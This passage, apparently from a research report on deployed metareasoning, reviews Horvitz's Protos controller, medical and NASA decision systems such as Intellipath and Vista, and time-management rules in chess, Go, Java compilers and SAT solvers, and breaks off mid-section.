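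They also tested Protos on a patient with very low blood pressure and a racing heart, using Dxnet, a network of 81 nodes. The cause was either congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, or hypovolemia, a dangerous loss of blood volume. A patient with hypovolemia needs fluids, while one with heart failure needs a diuretic to remove them, and the wrong treatment could be fatal in either case.

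Protos took 115 seconds to recommend treatment for heart failure, by which point the bounds had ruled out the alternative. When Horvitz and Rutledge lowered the patient's blood pressure, Protos raised the decay constant for heart-failure treatment from 0.001 to 0.008 and made the same recommendation after 30 seconds, while the bounds still allowed the alternative.

These runs show that the controller responded sensibly to urgency. To test whether it also made better decisions, Horvitz compared Protos with two simpler policies. One solved every subproblem before acting. The other, a threshold rule, stopped as soon as either bound crossed the treatment threshold and never estimated the value of computation. He scored each recommendation using the exact probability of each condition and the utilities that remained when it was made.

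The dissertation describes nine such comparisons, on ALARM, Dxnet and a smaller network called VentPlan. In the table, "settled" means a bound had crossed the threshold, so Protos and the threshold rule stopped at the same point.

| Decision and network | Why Protos stopped | Gain over full calculation | Gain over threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure or hypovolemia (ALARM) | Settled | 0.06 | 0 |
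| The same, with different findings | Delay not worth it | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| The same, with heart failure more urgent | Settled | 0.02 | 0 |
| Pneumonia or heart failure (VentPlan) | Delay not worth it | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| The same, second set of utilities | Settled | 0.05 | 0 |
| The same, third set of utilities | Settled | 0 | 0 |
| Lung clot or pneumonia (Dxnet) | Settled | 0.51 | 0 |
| The same, second set of utilities | Delay not worth it | 0.05 | 0.04 |
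| The same, third set of utilities | Settled | 0.16 | 0 |

Protos did at least as well as the full calculation in every case, but mostly because it stopped early rather than because of metareasoning. In six of the nine cases, the threshold rule would have stopped at the same moment with the same recommendation. In the other three, estimating the value of computation added between 0.01 and 0.04. The threshold rule isn't trivial to build, since it still needs bounds and a model of how utilities change with time. But it doesn't estimate the value of computation, which is what makes Protos an explicit metareasoning controller.

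The largest gain, 0.51, also depends on the extreme assumption that the correct treatment for pneumonia loses half its value in under 90 seconds. Horvitz admitted that he had exaggerated the stakes and the harm from delay compared with most medical situations, because the available networks were so small that the controller would otherwise have had little to do.

The second case in the table shows how stopping early can lead to the wrong treatment. Protos stopped after 89 seconds, with 11 of 108 subproblems solved (Horvitz used a different set of loop-cutting nodes here), and recommended fluids for hypovolemia. An instant exact calculation would have favoured treating heart failure. Protos still scored 0.21 against 0.18 for the full calculation, because a full run on ALARM took about 14 minutes and both treatments had lost value by then. Stopping early may be worthwhile on average over many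 patients, but a doctor would have to accept a recommendation that a full calculation from the same medical knowledge would have contradicted.

### Faults in the controller

Small changes in the assumed utilities could affect how long Protos ran and what it recommended. In one ALARM case, Horvitz lowered the utility of correctly treating a condition from 0.25 to 0.20, raised the utility of leaving it untreated from 0.02 to 0.10, and slowed the decay. Protos then ran for 232 seconds instead of 112 and reversed its recommendation. Few people could say whether they would accept a 75 or an 80 per cent chance of death to escape an illness, so an error of 0.05 in a utility seems hard to avoid.

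A decision that depends on someone's values should change when those values do, so this sensitivity isn't always a fault. It was a problem in Protos because the system treated its utilities as exact. Horvitz and Rutledge said they were looking for ways to identify cases where a small change would matter.

More urgency could also make Protos run longer. When Horvitz doubled the decay constant for heart-failure treatment in the case that had taken 89 seconds, Protos ran for 113 seconds. Horvitz and Rutledge explain that this happens when the threshold moves along with the bounds. As long as the threshold stays between them, solving another subproblem could still change the recommendation, and the estimated value of solving it stays positive.

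Two more faults came from the single-step assumption, which Protos shared with Russell and Wefald's game programs. The estimated value of computation sometimes fell to zero or below and later became positive again, so Protos could stop just before useful calculation. This happened in the 89-second case, where the estimate became positive again at about 120 seconds. Protos could also, by bad luck, work through one subproblem after another that looked worthwhile but didn't settle the question, while the patient's prospects got worse.

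As a partial remedy, Horvitz let Protos check whether solving two or more subproblems would have value when solving the next one seemed to have none. The check still took little computation, but it covered too few steps to detect the second rise in the 89-second case. In Horvitz's experience, such cases were uncommon, and the single-step estimate usually gave the same result as looking further ahead.

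### Exact methods were already faster

More seriously, ALARM and Dxnet didn't need an approximate method. Horvitz and Rutledge noted that several existing methods could solve both networks before bounded conditioning could finish. One was the exact clique-tree method that Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter published in 1988. It handles loops by grouping connected nodes into clusters, so it doesn't repeat the whole calculation for every combination of assumed values.

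This weakens the comparisons with full calculation. They show that stopping bounded conditioning early is better than letting it finish, but a hospital that wanted exact answers from ALARM would have used a faster method. A proper comparison would test Protos against the best exact method on the same computer.

Horvitz and Rutledge replied that Protos often needed only a small fraction of the full calculation, and that in some cases the ideal decision was clear within the first few seconds. A slow method that can stop early may therefore be more useful than a faster one that gives no answer until it finishes, but only when it stops before the exact method would finish. They give no running times for the exact methods, so readers can't tell how often that happened. If the clique-tree method took ten seconds on ALARM, it would have finished before Protos stopped in both ventilator cases and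 given an exact answer.

Published timings for ALARM on current computers are hard to find, but clock speeds allow a rough estimate. A 3.4 GHz processor has 200 times the clock speed of the one used in the 1989 tests. At that ratio, bounded conditioning would solve all 144 subproblems in about nine seconds instead of 29 minutes, and the bounds would halve every fifth of a second. The real times should be shorter because modern processors also do more in each cycle, and a good exact method should be faster still. A system this fast would not need a controller to decide whether the patient can wait for the answer.

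Horvitz and Rutledge also argued that control would matter more in larger networks, and they pointed to QMR-DT, a network for internal medicine that was still under development. Faster hardware doesn't refute this argument, because Gregory Cooper, one of Horvitz's collaborators, had shown that exact calculation in belief networks is NP-hard. In the worst case, every known method takes exponentially longer as networks grow, so no computer could do the exact calculation for a big enough network with enough loops. Protos could therefore have become more useful over time, but only if medical networks outgrew both the hardware and the exact methods.

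### What nobody tested

All the published results come from cases that Horvitz and his colleagues constructed. They report no trial of Protos with live patients and no experiment comparing clinicians' decisions with and without its advice. Protos could display graphs to justify when it stopped and what it recommended. Horvitz thought that real systems might need such explanations, but he reports no test of whether doctors understood or trusted them. Protos was an explicit metareasoning controller, and it failed the test for deployment only because it had no outside users. Later medical and space systems used some of its ideas.

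The cases also left out much of what makes an emergency hard. Someone had already narrowed the diagnosis to two possibilities, and Protos received the possible actions and their utilities as inputs. Horvitz assumed that no new information would arrive while Protos ran. In a real intensive-care unit, a nurse might take another blood-pressure reading before Protos had finished processing the last one, and a doctor might learn more from a quick test than from another minute of calculation.

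No one measured how much Protos would gain over a realistic mix of patients. Horvitz defined a measure for this but didn't calculate it, because doing so requires knowing how often each kind of case comes up. If most emergencies resembled the third VentPlan case, where Protos gained nothing, the controller would hardly be worth building.

Horvitz doubted that advising doctors was the best use of such a controller, at least with the networks he had. Physicians usually have more time to gather information and think than his cases allowed. He wrote that the penalties he had assumed for delay better suited a machine making fast decisions by itself, such as one that keeps a trauma patient stable or coordinates a manufacturing process.

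## Did it reach hospitals, mission control or consumer software?

Decision theory reached users through Eric Horvitz and his colleagues, but run-time control of computation apparently did not. Pathologists bought a diagnostic program that Horvitz had helped design, NASA flight controllers used a display system from his project at Rockwell, and Microsoft based its Office Assistant on his group's prototypes. These systems dealt with what a person should look at next or when a person might want help, but none is known to have weighed the value of its own computation.

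### Pathfinder and Intellipath

Pathfinder helps pathologists diagnose diseases of the lymph nodes. A group at Stanford and the University of Southern California began work on it in 1983 (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1992, *Toward Normative Expert Systems*). Lymph-node tissue is hard to read, and in a study of almost 9,000 cases of malignant lymphoma, specialists had to change up to 65 per cent of general pathologists' diagnoses of certain diseases. Hodgkin's disease had a 90 per cent chance of a cure with prompt treatment, but the chance could fall below 20 per cent if a pathologist mistook the disease for something harmless (Heckerman, Horvitz and Nathwani, 1989, *Update on the Pathfinder Project*).

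The pathologist reports what she sees under the microscope, and Pathfinder lists the possible diseases in order of probability. In one demonstration, she reports that follicles fill more than 90 per cent of the section, lie back to back and show prominent polarity. She asks what to look for next, and Pathfinder recommends monocytoid cells. These are prominent too, which leaves only the early phase of AIDS on the list.

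To choose that question, Pathfinder calculates the value of information for each feature the pathologist hasn't yet reported and subtracts the cost of observing it. It recommends the feature with the highest net value. If no feature has a positive net value, it suggests stopping and making a diagnosis.

Pathfinder converted dollar costs into risks of death. Bharat Nathwani, the project's main pathology expert, valued small risks at $20 per micromort, so a $1,000 test had to be worth at least 50 micromorts. If missing Hodgkin's disease lowers the chance of a cure by 70 percentage points, a $1,000 test with a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing that mistake is worth 70 micromorts, and Pathfinder would recommend it.

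An exact calculation would compare every possible plan of observation, such as "check feature 3, and check feature 2 only if feature 3 is present". With n features left, there are more than 2ⁿ plans, so Pathfinder's 130-plus features allowed more than 10³⁹. Its designers therefore assumed that the pathologist would make a diagnosis after one more observation. Anthony Gorry and Octo Barnett had introduced this single-step assumption in 1968, two decades before Russell and Wefald used it in Othello. Gorry and Barnett found that it did little harm to the accuracy of their program for congenital heart disease. The Pathfinder team had not run a similar test, but Nathwani was almost always impressed by the questions it produced.

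The single-step assumption limits Pathfinder's computation, but the designers imposed it once for every case, so it counts as a fixed limit under the test for deployment.

Pathfinder's developers had a good reason to control its questions more carefully. The first version followed a fixed path through a set of rules and asked so many irrelevant questions that the expert became frustrated. Later versions chose questions to suit the diseases still under consideration, first by how informative the answers would be and then by their net value. Heckerman and colleagues report no similar complaint about waiting for the program to compute.

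The diagnosis needed little computation. Two lymph-node diseases rarely occur in the same part of a node, so Pathfinder could assume that exactly one of its 60 or so diseases was present. The first probabilistic version also assumed that, once the disease is known, one feature gives no information about another. Under those assumptions, updating the probability of every disease after ten observations takes about 600 multiplications. Even when a surgeon is waiting for a result with the patient under anaesthetic, examining the tissue takes longer than the computation.

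The team got more from improving the medical knowledge. In 1989, Heckerman and colleagues used 53 cases to compare that version with one that represented the dependencies among features. The average loss from wrong diagnoses fell from 340 micromorts to 16, a gain worth roughly $6,000 per case at Nathwani's rate. The evidence for this difference was fairly weak because the losses varied so much between cases, but the expert also rated the new version's probabilities higher, at 8.9 out of 10 against 8.0. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (2016), an older study that went online later, concludes that the improved version was at least as accurate as the expert.

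Pathfinder had outside users. In *Integrated Expert Systems and Videodisc in Surgical Pathology*, Nathwani, Heckerman and colleagues describe a policy of building systems first for experiments and then for use. In 1988 the American Society of Clinical Pathologists began selling a commercial version, Intellipath, in North America. By 1992 about 200 pathologists were using it, some of them for training. It had versions for organs such as the breast, skin and stomach, and Stanford University's *Pathfinder*, a teaching slide, gives a total of about 20 tissue types. The commercial system still recommended further features to observe, according to Stanford University's *Commercial system*.

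Haddawy (1999) reports in *Introduction to This Special Issue* that several hundred Intellipath systems were in use worldwide by 1999. He credits the information to Horvitz, so it isn't an independent count. He also describes a 1997 evaluation, with Nathwani as first author, in which pathologists made significantly more correct diagnoses with the lymph-node program than without it. A grant record on Grantome describes plans for a randomised trial with general pathologists and a study of their attitudes to decision support.

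Intellipath is a successful example of decision theory in medicine. It reached paying customers within about five years and stayed in use for at least a decade. It estimated the value of outside information but had no controller for its own computation.

### Vista at Mission Control

Vista, which is unrelated to the later version of Windows, was designed for flight controllers at Mission Control in Houston, who had much less time. They monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems through temperature and pressure readings sent from the spacecraft. *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, a 1995 conference paper by Horvitz and Barry, sets out a way to decide which information to show them. Matthew Barry worked in the Propulsion Systems Section at NASA's Johnson Space Center. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to the Display of Information for Time-Critical Decisions*, by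 Horvitz, Ruokangas and colleagues, describes the project as a collaboration between his section and two parts of Rockwell, the aerospace company.

The existing displays were cluttered. A controller worried about an engine could call up extra screens, but Horvitz and Barry note that these could become a burden when a decision was urgent, especially for trainees. Vista used belief networks to infer which faults would explain the readings. The networks also represented how sensors fail, because a strange temperature reading might come from a healthy engine with a broken sensor.

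Vista ranked the possible faults by probability and, separately, by how critical they were, and the two rankings can differ a lot. For example, one fault changes the mixture of fuel and oxidiser, which can make the exhaust hot enough to destroy important engine parts. A controller should see that possibility early, even if a less urgent fault is more likely.

To rank faults by urgency, the Vista team developed a measure called the *expected cost of delayed action*:

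expected cost of delay = (expected value of the best action now) − (expected value of the best action at a later time)

Horvitz and Barry also introduced the *expected value of revealed information*, which measures the benefit of showing a piece of information to the user. Vista could then show more detail about the subsystems that mattered most and less about the rest.

Vista weighed whether to show a controller more information. Another graph may help her choose the right action, but reading it takes time while an engine overheats. This is close to metareasoning, except that the scarce resource is the controller's attention. These two measures do not determine how long Vista itself should spend on inference.

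The evidence that NASA used Vista is good but thin. In *Vista Goes Online*, Barry, Horvitz and colleagues describe the project's move from a prototype, Vista-I, to a workstation program, Vista-II. The abstract adds that Vista-II was then going through certification for Mission Control, and that the team believed it would be the first use of automated decision-theoretic reasoning in real-time spacecraft operations. Horvitz writes in a later paper that controllers had used Vista. In 1999, Haddawy reported several years of use and said that programmers at Johnson Space Center were building Vista's ideas into other monitoring software. Neither Horvitz nor Haddawy gives the number of users or says how often Vista changed a controller's decision.

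### Asking surgeons what a delay costs

Horvitz brought the cost-of-delay measure back to medicine in a 1997 paper with Adam Seiver, who worked in critical care at Stanford's medical school. *Time-Critical Action* (Horvitz and Seiver, 2013, the date of the online version) was meant to help paramedics decide which accident victims to take to hospital first.

A full model of an injured patient is laborious to build, because the designer has to specify how the patient's condition at each moment depends on the condition and treatment at the moment before, and how long each sign takes to appear. Horvitz and Seiver instead asked trauma experts how a patient's chance of survival would change with the delay before treatment at a trauma centre. The experts' answers gave a curve for each class of injury, so the model didn't need to represent what happens to the patient during the delay.

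They had used the same shortcut in Vista, where the experts judged the final outcome of a fault given the corrective action and how long the fault had lasted. The shortcut suits problems that follow a well-understood course once they start and where the first response matters most. It works less well when a doctor keeps switching between tests and treatment, because the outcome then depends on the whole sequence.

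In the paper's example, paramedics find an unconscious motorcyclist. The most likely explanation is a severe, permanent brain injury, for which quick treatment usually makes little difference. But there is a 10 per cent chance of bleeding inside the skull, which is urgent. If an hour's delay lowers the chance of surviving such a bleed from 70 to 30 per cent, the possible bleed means that the delay lowers his overall chance of survival by 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, or four percentage points. If the same delay lowers a second victim's chance by only one point, the paramedics should treat the motorcyclist first, even though his most likely injury is not urgent.

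Because the survival curves bend, ten more minutes might do little harm just after an accident and a lot half an hour later. Horvitz and Seiver therefore averaged the harm from delay over the possible times since the injury. They also allowed for traffic and treatment at the scene. If paramedics need 8 minutes to give a patient fluids that reverse 15 minutes of decline, she gains 7 minutes. If the fluids reverse only 5 minutes of decline, the ambulance should leave at once.

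The measure assumes that whoever acts later will choose the best action. Horvitz and Seiver call it an upper bound on the loss from delay, but their formulas make it a lower bound, because a later mistake can only add to that loss. They give a second formula that includes the chance of such mistakes.

The model also simplifies patients by giving each one a single primary problem, although two injuries together may be more urgent than either alone.

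A controller like the one in Protos needs to estimate both the harm from delay and the benefit of computing for longer. Protos could have used these curves to estimate the harm from another 12 seconds of inference. Horvitz and Seiver used them to estimate the harm from time spent on ambulance journeys, and they include no estimate of the benefit of computing for longer. The delays in their problem last many minutes, so saving a few seconds of computation would rarely change who survives. Their program also recommended which signs to check next, which is again a judgment about the value of outside information. They call it an experimental system and report no use by paramedics.

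### Ventilators and intensive care

Two other Stanford projects dealt with patients in intensive care. One of them, VentPlan, predicted how a patient would respond to different mechanical ventilator settings, then ranked the settings and recommended the best. Horvitz borrowed its belief network to test Protos, and Geoffrey Rutledge, the physician who supplied Protos's utilities, was one of VentPlan's developers. VentPlan was a research prototype, and there is no clear evidence that hospital staff relied on it for routine care. Its rankings also would not make it a metareasoner, because ranking treatments is an object-level task.

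Guardian, from Barbara Hayes-Roth's group, has a better claim because it used metalevel control. It monitored patient data, which could arrive faster than the program could analyse it, so it had to choose which data to process and which reasoning to do first. It chose by ranking its options against current priorities, and is not known to have weighed the benefit of each computation against the time it would take. The group developed Guardian with simulated patients, and it seems to have remained a prototype.

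### The Office Assistant and idle computers

By 1995, Horvitz was at Microsoft Research. His group's Lumière project tried to infer a user's goal from her recent actions, the state of the program and the words in her questions. It also estimated how likely she was to want help at that moment. The Office Assistant in Office 97 was based on Lumière prototypes, and Haddawy calls it the most widely distributed application of Bayesian inference.

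Microsoft left much of Horvitz and his colleagues' Lumière research out of Office 97. Their 1998 account explains that the product used Bayesian inference to interpret the questions people typed, while a simpler set of rules decided when the animated character should appear with a tip. Microsoft did not ship the part that weighed the expected benefit of offering help.

Even the full Lumière prototype would fail the test. It could weigh the distraction of an unwanted tip against the chance that the tip would be useful, but that comparison determined whether to interrupt the user, not how long the program should keep reasoning.

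In 1996, Microsoft also released Pregnancy and Child Care, an online health service for parents. A parent entered a child's main symptom, and the service repeatedly worked out the best next question to ask. Like Intellipath, it chose which outside information to gather.

Windows may have come closer to controlling computation. In his dissertation, Horvitz treated idle time as a chance to calculate some of the weights that bounded conditioning would need later. He then developed a general theory of what a computer should work on while it waits for its user. Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, included SuperFetch, which learned which programs people tended to use and loaded them into memory in advance.

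The two ideas are similar, but it is unclear whether Horvitz's theory influenced SuperFetch. It is also unclear whether SuperFetch weighed benefits against drawbacks while running or followed rules that engineers had tuned beforehand. A program can predict what the user will open next without estimating the value of any computation, so the similarity isn't enough to count SuperFetch as a deployed metareasoner.

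### What made doctors difficult customers

Medical advice programs struggled to gain acceptance even when they were accurate. In the 1960s and early 1970s, several programs based on probability diagnosed patients more accurately than experienced physicians, according to Heckerman and colleagues. Researchers still criticised them for covering problems too narrow to reflect realistic clinical situations.

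Entering the data was one obstacle. A pathologist using Pathfinder had to find each feature and report it in the program's terms, and even experts disagreed about what the terms meant. One expert called Sternberg-Reed cells "rare" if a section of four square centimetres had one to five of them, while another set the limit at ten. Four experts had to agree on definitions before the program could use such words. Intellipath also came with a videodisc of images to help users who had trouble recognising a feature.

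Pathfinder's reasoning also had to fit the way pathologists worked. Early versions compared individual diseases, while pathologists preferred to start with groups of similar ones, and users found the program's questions confusing. The team changed the program to let users group the diseases in several ways. Horvitz treated this too as a resource problem, in which the limits were those of the user's mind rather than the computer.

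Trust may still be an obstacle. *Evaluating the Performance of LYDIA*, a 2026 study of a commercial program that finds tumours in images of lymph nodes, attributes the limited clinical use of such tools to concerns about trust and about AI displacing pathologists. This is weak evidence, because it is a passing remark in the introduction and concerns a very different technology. Fear of being sued for following bad advice could also have discouraged doctors, but Heckerman and colleagues don't mention liability as a problem for Intellipath.

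These obstacles help explain why hospitals didn't adopt something like Protos, but not why Intellipath, which overcame them, had no metareasoning. They also don't apply to the Office Assistant. The designers of both products could have added run-time control of computation without asking users to enter more data or learn a new way of working. It's more likely that they left it out because the computation was already fast enough for the task, at least in Intellipath.

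Pathfinder, like Protos, was sensitive to the utilities it was given, and this obstacle did affect metareasoning in particular. The best diagnosis to act on could change significantly with the patient's preferences, and Pathfinder's developers thought that assessing every patient's utilities would be extremely time-consuming and expensive. So they had Pathfinder give probabilities without recommending a diagnosis, and left the decision to the doctors and the patient.

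Pathfinder's developers kept its recommendations about what to observe because these hardly depended on the utilities. In an informal test, they replaced Nathwani's detailed judgements with a crude scale that counted only one mistake, confusing a benign disease with a malignant one. The recommendations were often similar. Pathfinder could therefore use one person's preferences for everyone, but Protos probably could not have done the same. Its utilities determined both when it stopped and what it recommended, and it had to recommend a treatment to be useful.

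Regulation may be another obstacle, and a program like Protos would face it today. In 2016, the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can review the basis for its advice and don't have to rely mainly on it. In September 2022, the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance that excluded software for time-critical decisions from the exemption, partly because a doctor in an emergency may not have time to check the reasoning. Advice on whether to ventilate a patient within the next minute is a clear example.

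A rule from 2016 or 2022 can't have influenced what Horvitz, Rutledge or a hospital did in the 1990s. Blaming regulation for the rarity of metareasoning in that decade would require evidence that the rules then in force stopped a particular system or discouraged someone from developing it. NASA required Vista to be certified, and it still reached Mission Control.

The table sets out who used each system and what its calculations were about.

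| System | Outside users | What it valued or ranked | Deployed explicit metareasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellipath | About 200 pathologists in 1992; several hundred systems by 1999 | Outside information: the next feature to observe | No: widely used, but did not value computation |
| Vista | Flight controllers, for several years by 1999 | The display of information and the cost of delayed action | No: used, but did not value computation |
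| Trauma triage program | None reported | The cost of delayed treatment; the next sign to check | No |
| VentPlan | No clear evidence of routine use | Ventilator settings | No |
| Guardian | None known | Its own reasoning steps, by priority | No: had metalevel control, but no known weighing of benefit against cost |
| Office Assistant | Users of Office 97 | Likely meanings of a typed question | No: very widely used, but did not value computation |
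| Pregnancy and Child Care | Parents using Microsoft's online service | Outside information: the next question | No |
| SuperFetch | Users of Windows Vista | Programs the user was likely to open | Unclear |

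## What controlled computation in other fielded software?

A pathologist using Intellipath spent far longer at the microscope than the program spent computing. In other software, computing time was the bottleneck. A chess program loses the game if its clock runs out, and a Java program slows down while its compiler is working. Engineers had to decide how much such software should compute, and most of them used rules tuned in advance. There is at least one clear exception, an advertising system that Alibaba put into service in 2020. A research version of Java and a solver for logic problems came close to passing the test for deployment.

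### Chess clocks

A tournament chess program has to divide a limited amount of time among its moves. Most programs search one move ahead, then two, and so on, a method called *iterative deepening*. If time runs out, the program plays the best move from the last search it completed.

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Time Management* describes the simplest way to divide time among a chess program's moves. When one limit covers the whole game, the program typically assumes that 25 to 40 moves remain and divides the time left by that number.

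Robert Hyatt published a more refined rule in 1984, for the program Cray Blitz. It divides the time left by the number of moves until the next time control, then multiplies the result by a factor. The factor is 2 when the program leaves its book of memorised openings, and falls by 0.1 with each move until it reaches 1. With 100 minutes left for 40 moves, Cray Blitz would spend five minutes on its first move out of the book instead of two and a half. *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Baier and Winands, 2015) reports that Hyatt had noticed that grandmasters play standard openings quickly, think longest just afterwards, and then speed up. He copied this habit without estimating what the extra search was worth.

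Modern programs also adjust the time for a move during the search. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, first calculates a target and a maximum time for the move from the time left and the number of moves played. Suppose each side started with ten minutes and Stockfish has five minutes left at its 21st move. The formula in its 2025 source code gives a target of about 14 seconds and a maximum of about 96 seconds.

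Stockfish then multiplies the target by three factors, which it updates after each round of deepening. The figures below are for a single processor thread when the best move was stable in the previous search.

| Sign | If the position looks settled | If it looks unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Score compared with earlier searches | Steady: × 0.58 | Falling sharply: × 1.68 |
| Rounds since the best move last changed | More than eight: × 0.92 | Eight or fewer: × 1.93 |
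| Recent changes of best move | None: × 0.99 | One: × 2.84 |

In a fully settled position, the target falls to about 7.5 seconds. If more than 97 per cent of the search has gone into a single move, Stockfish can stop sooner, after about five seconds. In a fully unsettled position, the target rises to 132 seconds, so the 96-second maximum applies instead. Versions from before the end of 2022 used the same three factors with different constants.

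These signs are a reasonable guide to the value of searching. If the best move keeps changing, another round may well change it again. But Stockfish doesn't estimate how much better its move would become, or how useful the same seconds would be later in the game. Its developers settle that tradeoff beforehand by playing one version against another. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20250224-1815* (2025) records a small correction to the time limit, tested in 136,832 games with 35,625 wins and 35,518 losses. Stockfish therefore has a compiled policy and gets a partial grade.

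Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that uses a neural network, comes a little closer to metareasoning. Its smart pruning feature, on by default, stops the search when no other move can overtake the current best in the time remaining. The threshold rule that Horvitz compared with Protos used similar logic. Neither rule has to estimate the value of time, because a computation that cannot change the choice isn't worth any time.

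The saved time is useful only if there is another move to use it on. In *LCZero doesn't search for 30 seconds*, a forum thread about a chess analysis service, a user asks how to make Leela use its full 30 seconds on a position. Smart pruning, Leela's default, suits a match, but someone analysing a single position may want a more reliable score even after the best move is settled. The user has to turn smart pruning off because the program doesn't estimate how much the extra time is worth to them.

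Early stopping also makes it harder to budget for later moves. Leela Chess Zero's *PR1195* describes a time manager that estimates how many moves remain, how fast the search will run and how much of the last search it can reuse. If Leela has 300 seconds for 30 moves and searches 10,000 positions a second, it can search 100,000 new positions per move. If it can reuse a fifth of each search, the total rises to 125,000. None of these quantities stays constant, so the developers had to adjust for all of them, but they still budgeted positions rather than the expected improvement in play.

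### How much good timing was worth in Go

Go programs that use simulated games can stop after any simulation, which makes them easier to control than a chess program that has to finish a round. Huang, Coulom and Lin tested several time-management rules in Erica, a tournament program, in *Time Management for Monte-Carlo Tree Search Applied to the Game of Go*. Erica had 40 seconds per game against GNU Go, an older program that had no time limit.

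Erica won 13 per cent of its games when it spent a twentieth of its remaining time on each move, and 43 per cent when it spent an eightieth, even though its average time per game fell from 36.5 to 27.2 seconds. The first rule wasted most of the time on the opening. Huang and colleagues then moved some time from the opening to the middle game, and extended the search when the move with the most simulations did not also have the highest score. These changes raised the win rate to about 55 per cent.

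The programmers' last change was to double the search time when Erica's estimated chance of winning fell below 40 per cent. This raised the win rate to 60 per cent. Time saved for later is useless if the game is already lost, so a program that is behind should use more of it now. The programmers worked this out in advance, and during play Erica only checked whether the estimate was below 40 per cent.

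Baier and Winands studied a rule called STOP, which resembles Leela's smart pruning. Suppose a program has run 1,000 simulations in half its planned time, so it has time for about 1,000 more, and the leading move has had 450 more simulations than the runner-up. If all the remaining simulations went to the runner-up, it could still catch up, so a cautious rule would continue the search. But if only 40 per cent are likely to go to the runner-up, it will gain about 400 at most and remain behind, so STOP ends the search.

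They tested the rule in a program called Orego on a 13×13 board, with about 30 seconds per game.

| Rule for Orego's time | Games won against GNU Go |
|---|---|
| The same time for every move | 27.6% |
| Time left divided by the expected number of moves | 25.5% |
| The same, multiplied by 2.5 | 32.0% |
| Stop only when the runner-up cannot catch up | 25.3% |
| The same, with planned times doubled | 36.7% |
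| Stop when the runner-up probably won't catch up, with planned times multiplied by 2.5 | 39.1% |

Stopping searches early did not help Orego by itself, because the saved time went to the end of the game, when it was less useful. It helped when Orego planned longer searches from the start, expecting to cut many of them short. With the same time for every move, Orego needed 49 seconds per game to match the results it got with the best rule in 30 seconds.

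But about half the improvement over the basic division came from spending more time early in the game, which doesn't require any information about the position. Against a program that used the basic division, STOP won 65 per cent of games at Connect-4 but only 55 per cent at Othello.

None of these experiments included a controller that calculated the value of computation. Hay and colleagues' modified version of Pachi comes closest to a direct test, and no similar test seems to exist for a leading chess program.

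### When is code worth recompiling?

A Java program usually reaches the user as *bytecode*, instructions for an imaginary computer. A program called a virtual machine carries out these instructions on a real computer. Many virtual machines have a *just-in-time compiler*, which translates parts of the program into machine code while the program runs. A more careful translation produces faster code but takes longer, and the extra time is wasted if the program finishes soon afterwards.

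IBM researchers built a cost-benefit controller for this decision in Jalapeño, a research virtual machine that later became the open-source Jikes RVM. According to the *Adaptive Optimization System* chapter of the Jikes RVM user guide, the controller chooses the optimisation level for each method (a named block of code) that minimises compilation time plus the method's running time afterwards. It recompiles only if that total is less than the future running time of the current code.

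The controller needs three estimates:

- **Compile time** is proportional to the size of the method, apart from a possible fixed amount, with constants that the developers measured beforehand.
- **Speed-up** is a constant for each level of optimisation, also measured beforehand.
- **Future running time** equals the method's running time so far. The controller estimates this by checking at intervals which method is running.

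Suppose light optimisation of a method takes 0.1 seconds and makes it four times as fast, while heavy optimisation takes 0.3 seconds and makes it five times as fast.

| Running time so far | Leave it alone | Light optimisation | Heavy optimisation | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 s | 0.10 s | 0.10 + 0.025 = 0.125 s | 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.32 s | Leave it |
| 0.20 s | 0.20 s | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 s | 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34 s | Light |

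After the light optimisation, the controller adjusts its records as though the method had always run at the new speed, so 0.20 seconds becomes 0.05. Heavy optimisation would now cut the running time by a fifth, which makes up for the 0.3 seconds it takes only if the method has at least 1.5 seconds left to run. The controller therefore waits until the adjusted total reaches 1.5 seconds.

Assuming that every method is halfway through its life limits the damage from a bad guess. Light optimisation breaks even at about 0.13 seconds. If the program ends just after the controller recompiles at that point, the recompilation has wasted 0.1 seconds. If the program runs for hours, the controller should have recompiled at the start, and waiting has also lost 0.1 seconds. In this simple case, the loss is never more than the time of one compilation.

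The developers' experience supported using the explicit calculation. Their first version used an adjustable threshold to pick out busy methods, and the controller considered only those. They later cut the overhead of the whole system by a factor of about 100 and dropped the threshold, which they report made the system more effective and left fewer settings to tune. The 2000 paper that introduced the system, *Adaptive optimization in the Jalapeño JVM* by Arnold, Fink, Grove, Hind and Sweeney, had already found that sampling had low overhead and could improve performance both at start-up and later.

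Jikes RVM meets the first three conditions of the test, although it improves the speed of code rather than an answer. While running, its controller estimates how much time optimisation would save, compares that with the compile time, and acts on the result. The fourth condition is doubtful because the developers designed the system for research on this kind of optimisation, and its outside users were mainly other researchers, who relied on it for experiments rather than for running services such as a bank or a website.

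HotSpot, the standard virtual machine for Java, uses counters instead. An older version for servers compiled a method after roughly 10,000 calls and loop repetitions, and a version for desktop computers did so after 1,500. Since 2014, HotSpot has compiled in stages by default. It compiles a method quickly after about 200 calls and optimises it fully after about 5,000, or sooner if the method contains busy loops.

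HotSpot also raises these thresholds when many methods are waiting for the compiler. With two compiler threads and twelve methods in the queue for full optimisation, the threshold rises from 5,000 calls to 15,000. This takes some account of demand for the compiler, because a method must be called more often to qualify for compilation when the compiler is busy. But HotSpot doesn't estimate how much time a compilation will take or save, so it has a compiled policy.

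For a method of a given size, Jikes RVM's calculation reduces to a threshold, such as 0.13 seconds of running time in the example, so a well-chosen call count could trigger compilation at about the same time. The explicit calculation has an advantage when methods differ in size, because it waits longer before compiling a large one. It is unclear how much this matters in practice, since Jikes RVM and HotSpot differ in many other ways, and a fair test would need to run both rules in the same virtual machine.

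### Restarting a stuck solver

Satisfiability solvers look for true or false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the whole formula true. Engineers use them for tasks such as checking chip designs and software. A solver guesses some values, works out the consequences and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. After a bad early guess, it can search fruitlessly for hours, so restarting with different guesses is often faster.

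Suppose half of a solver's attempts succeed in one second and the other half take 1,000 seconds. The average time depends greatly on when the solver gives up on an attempt.

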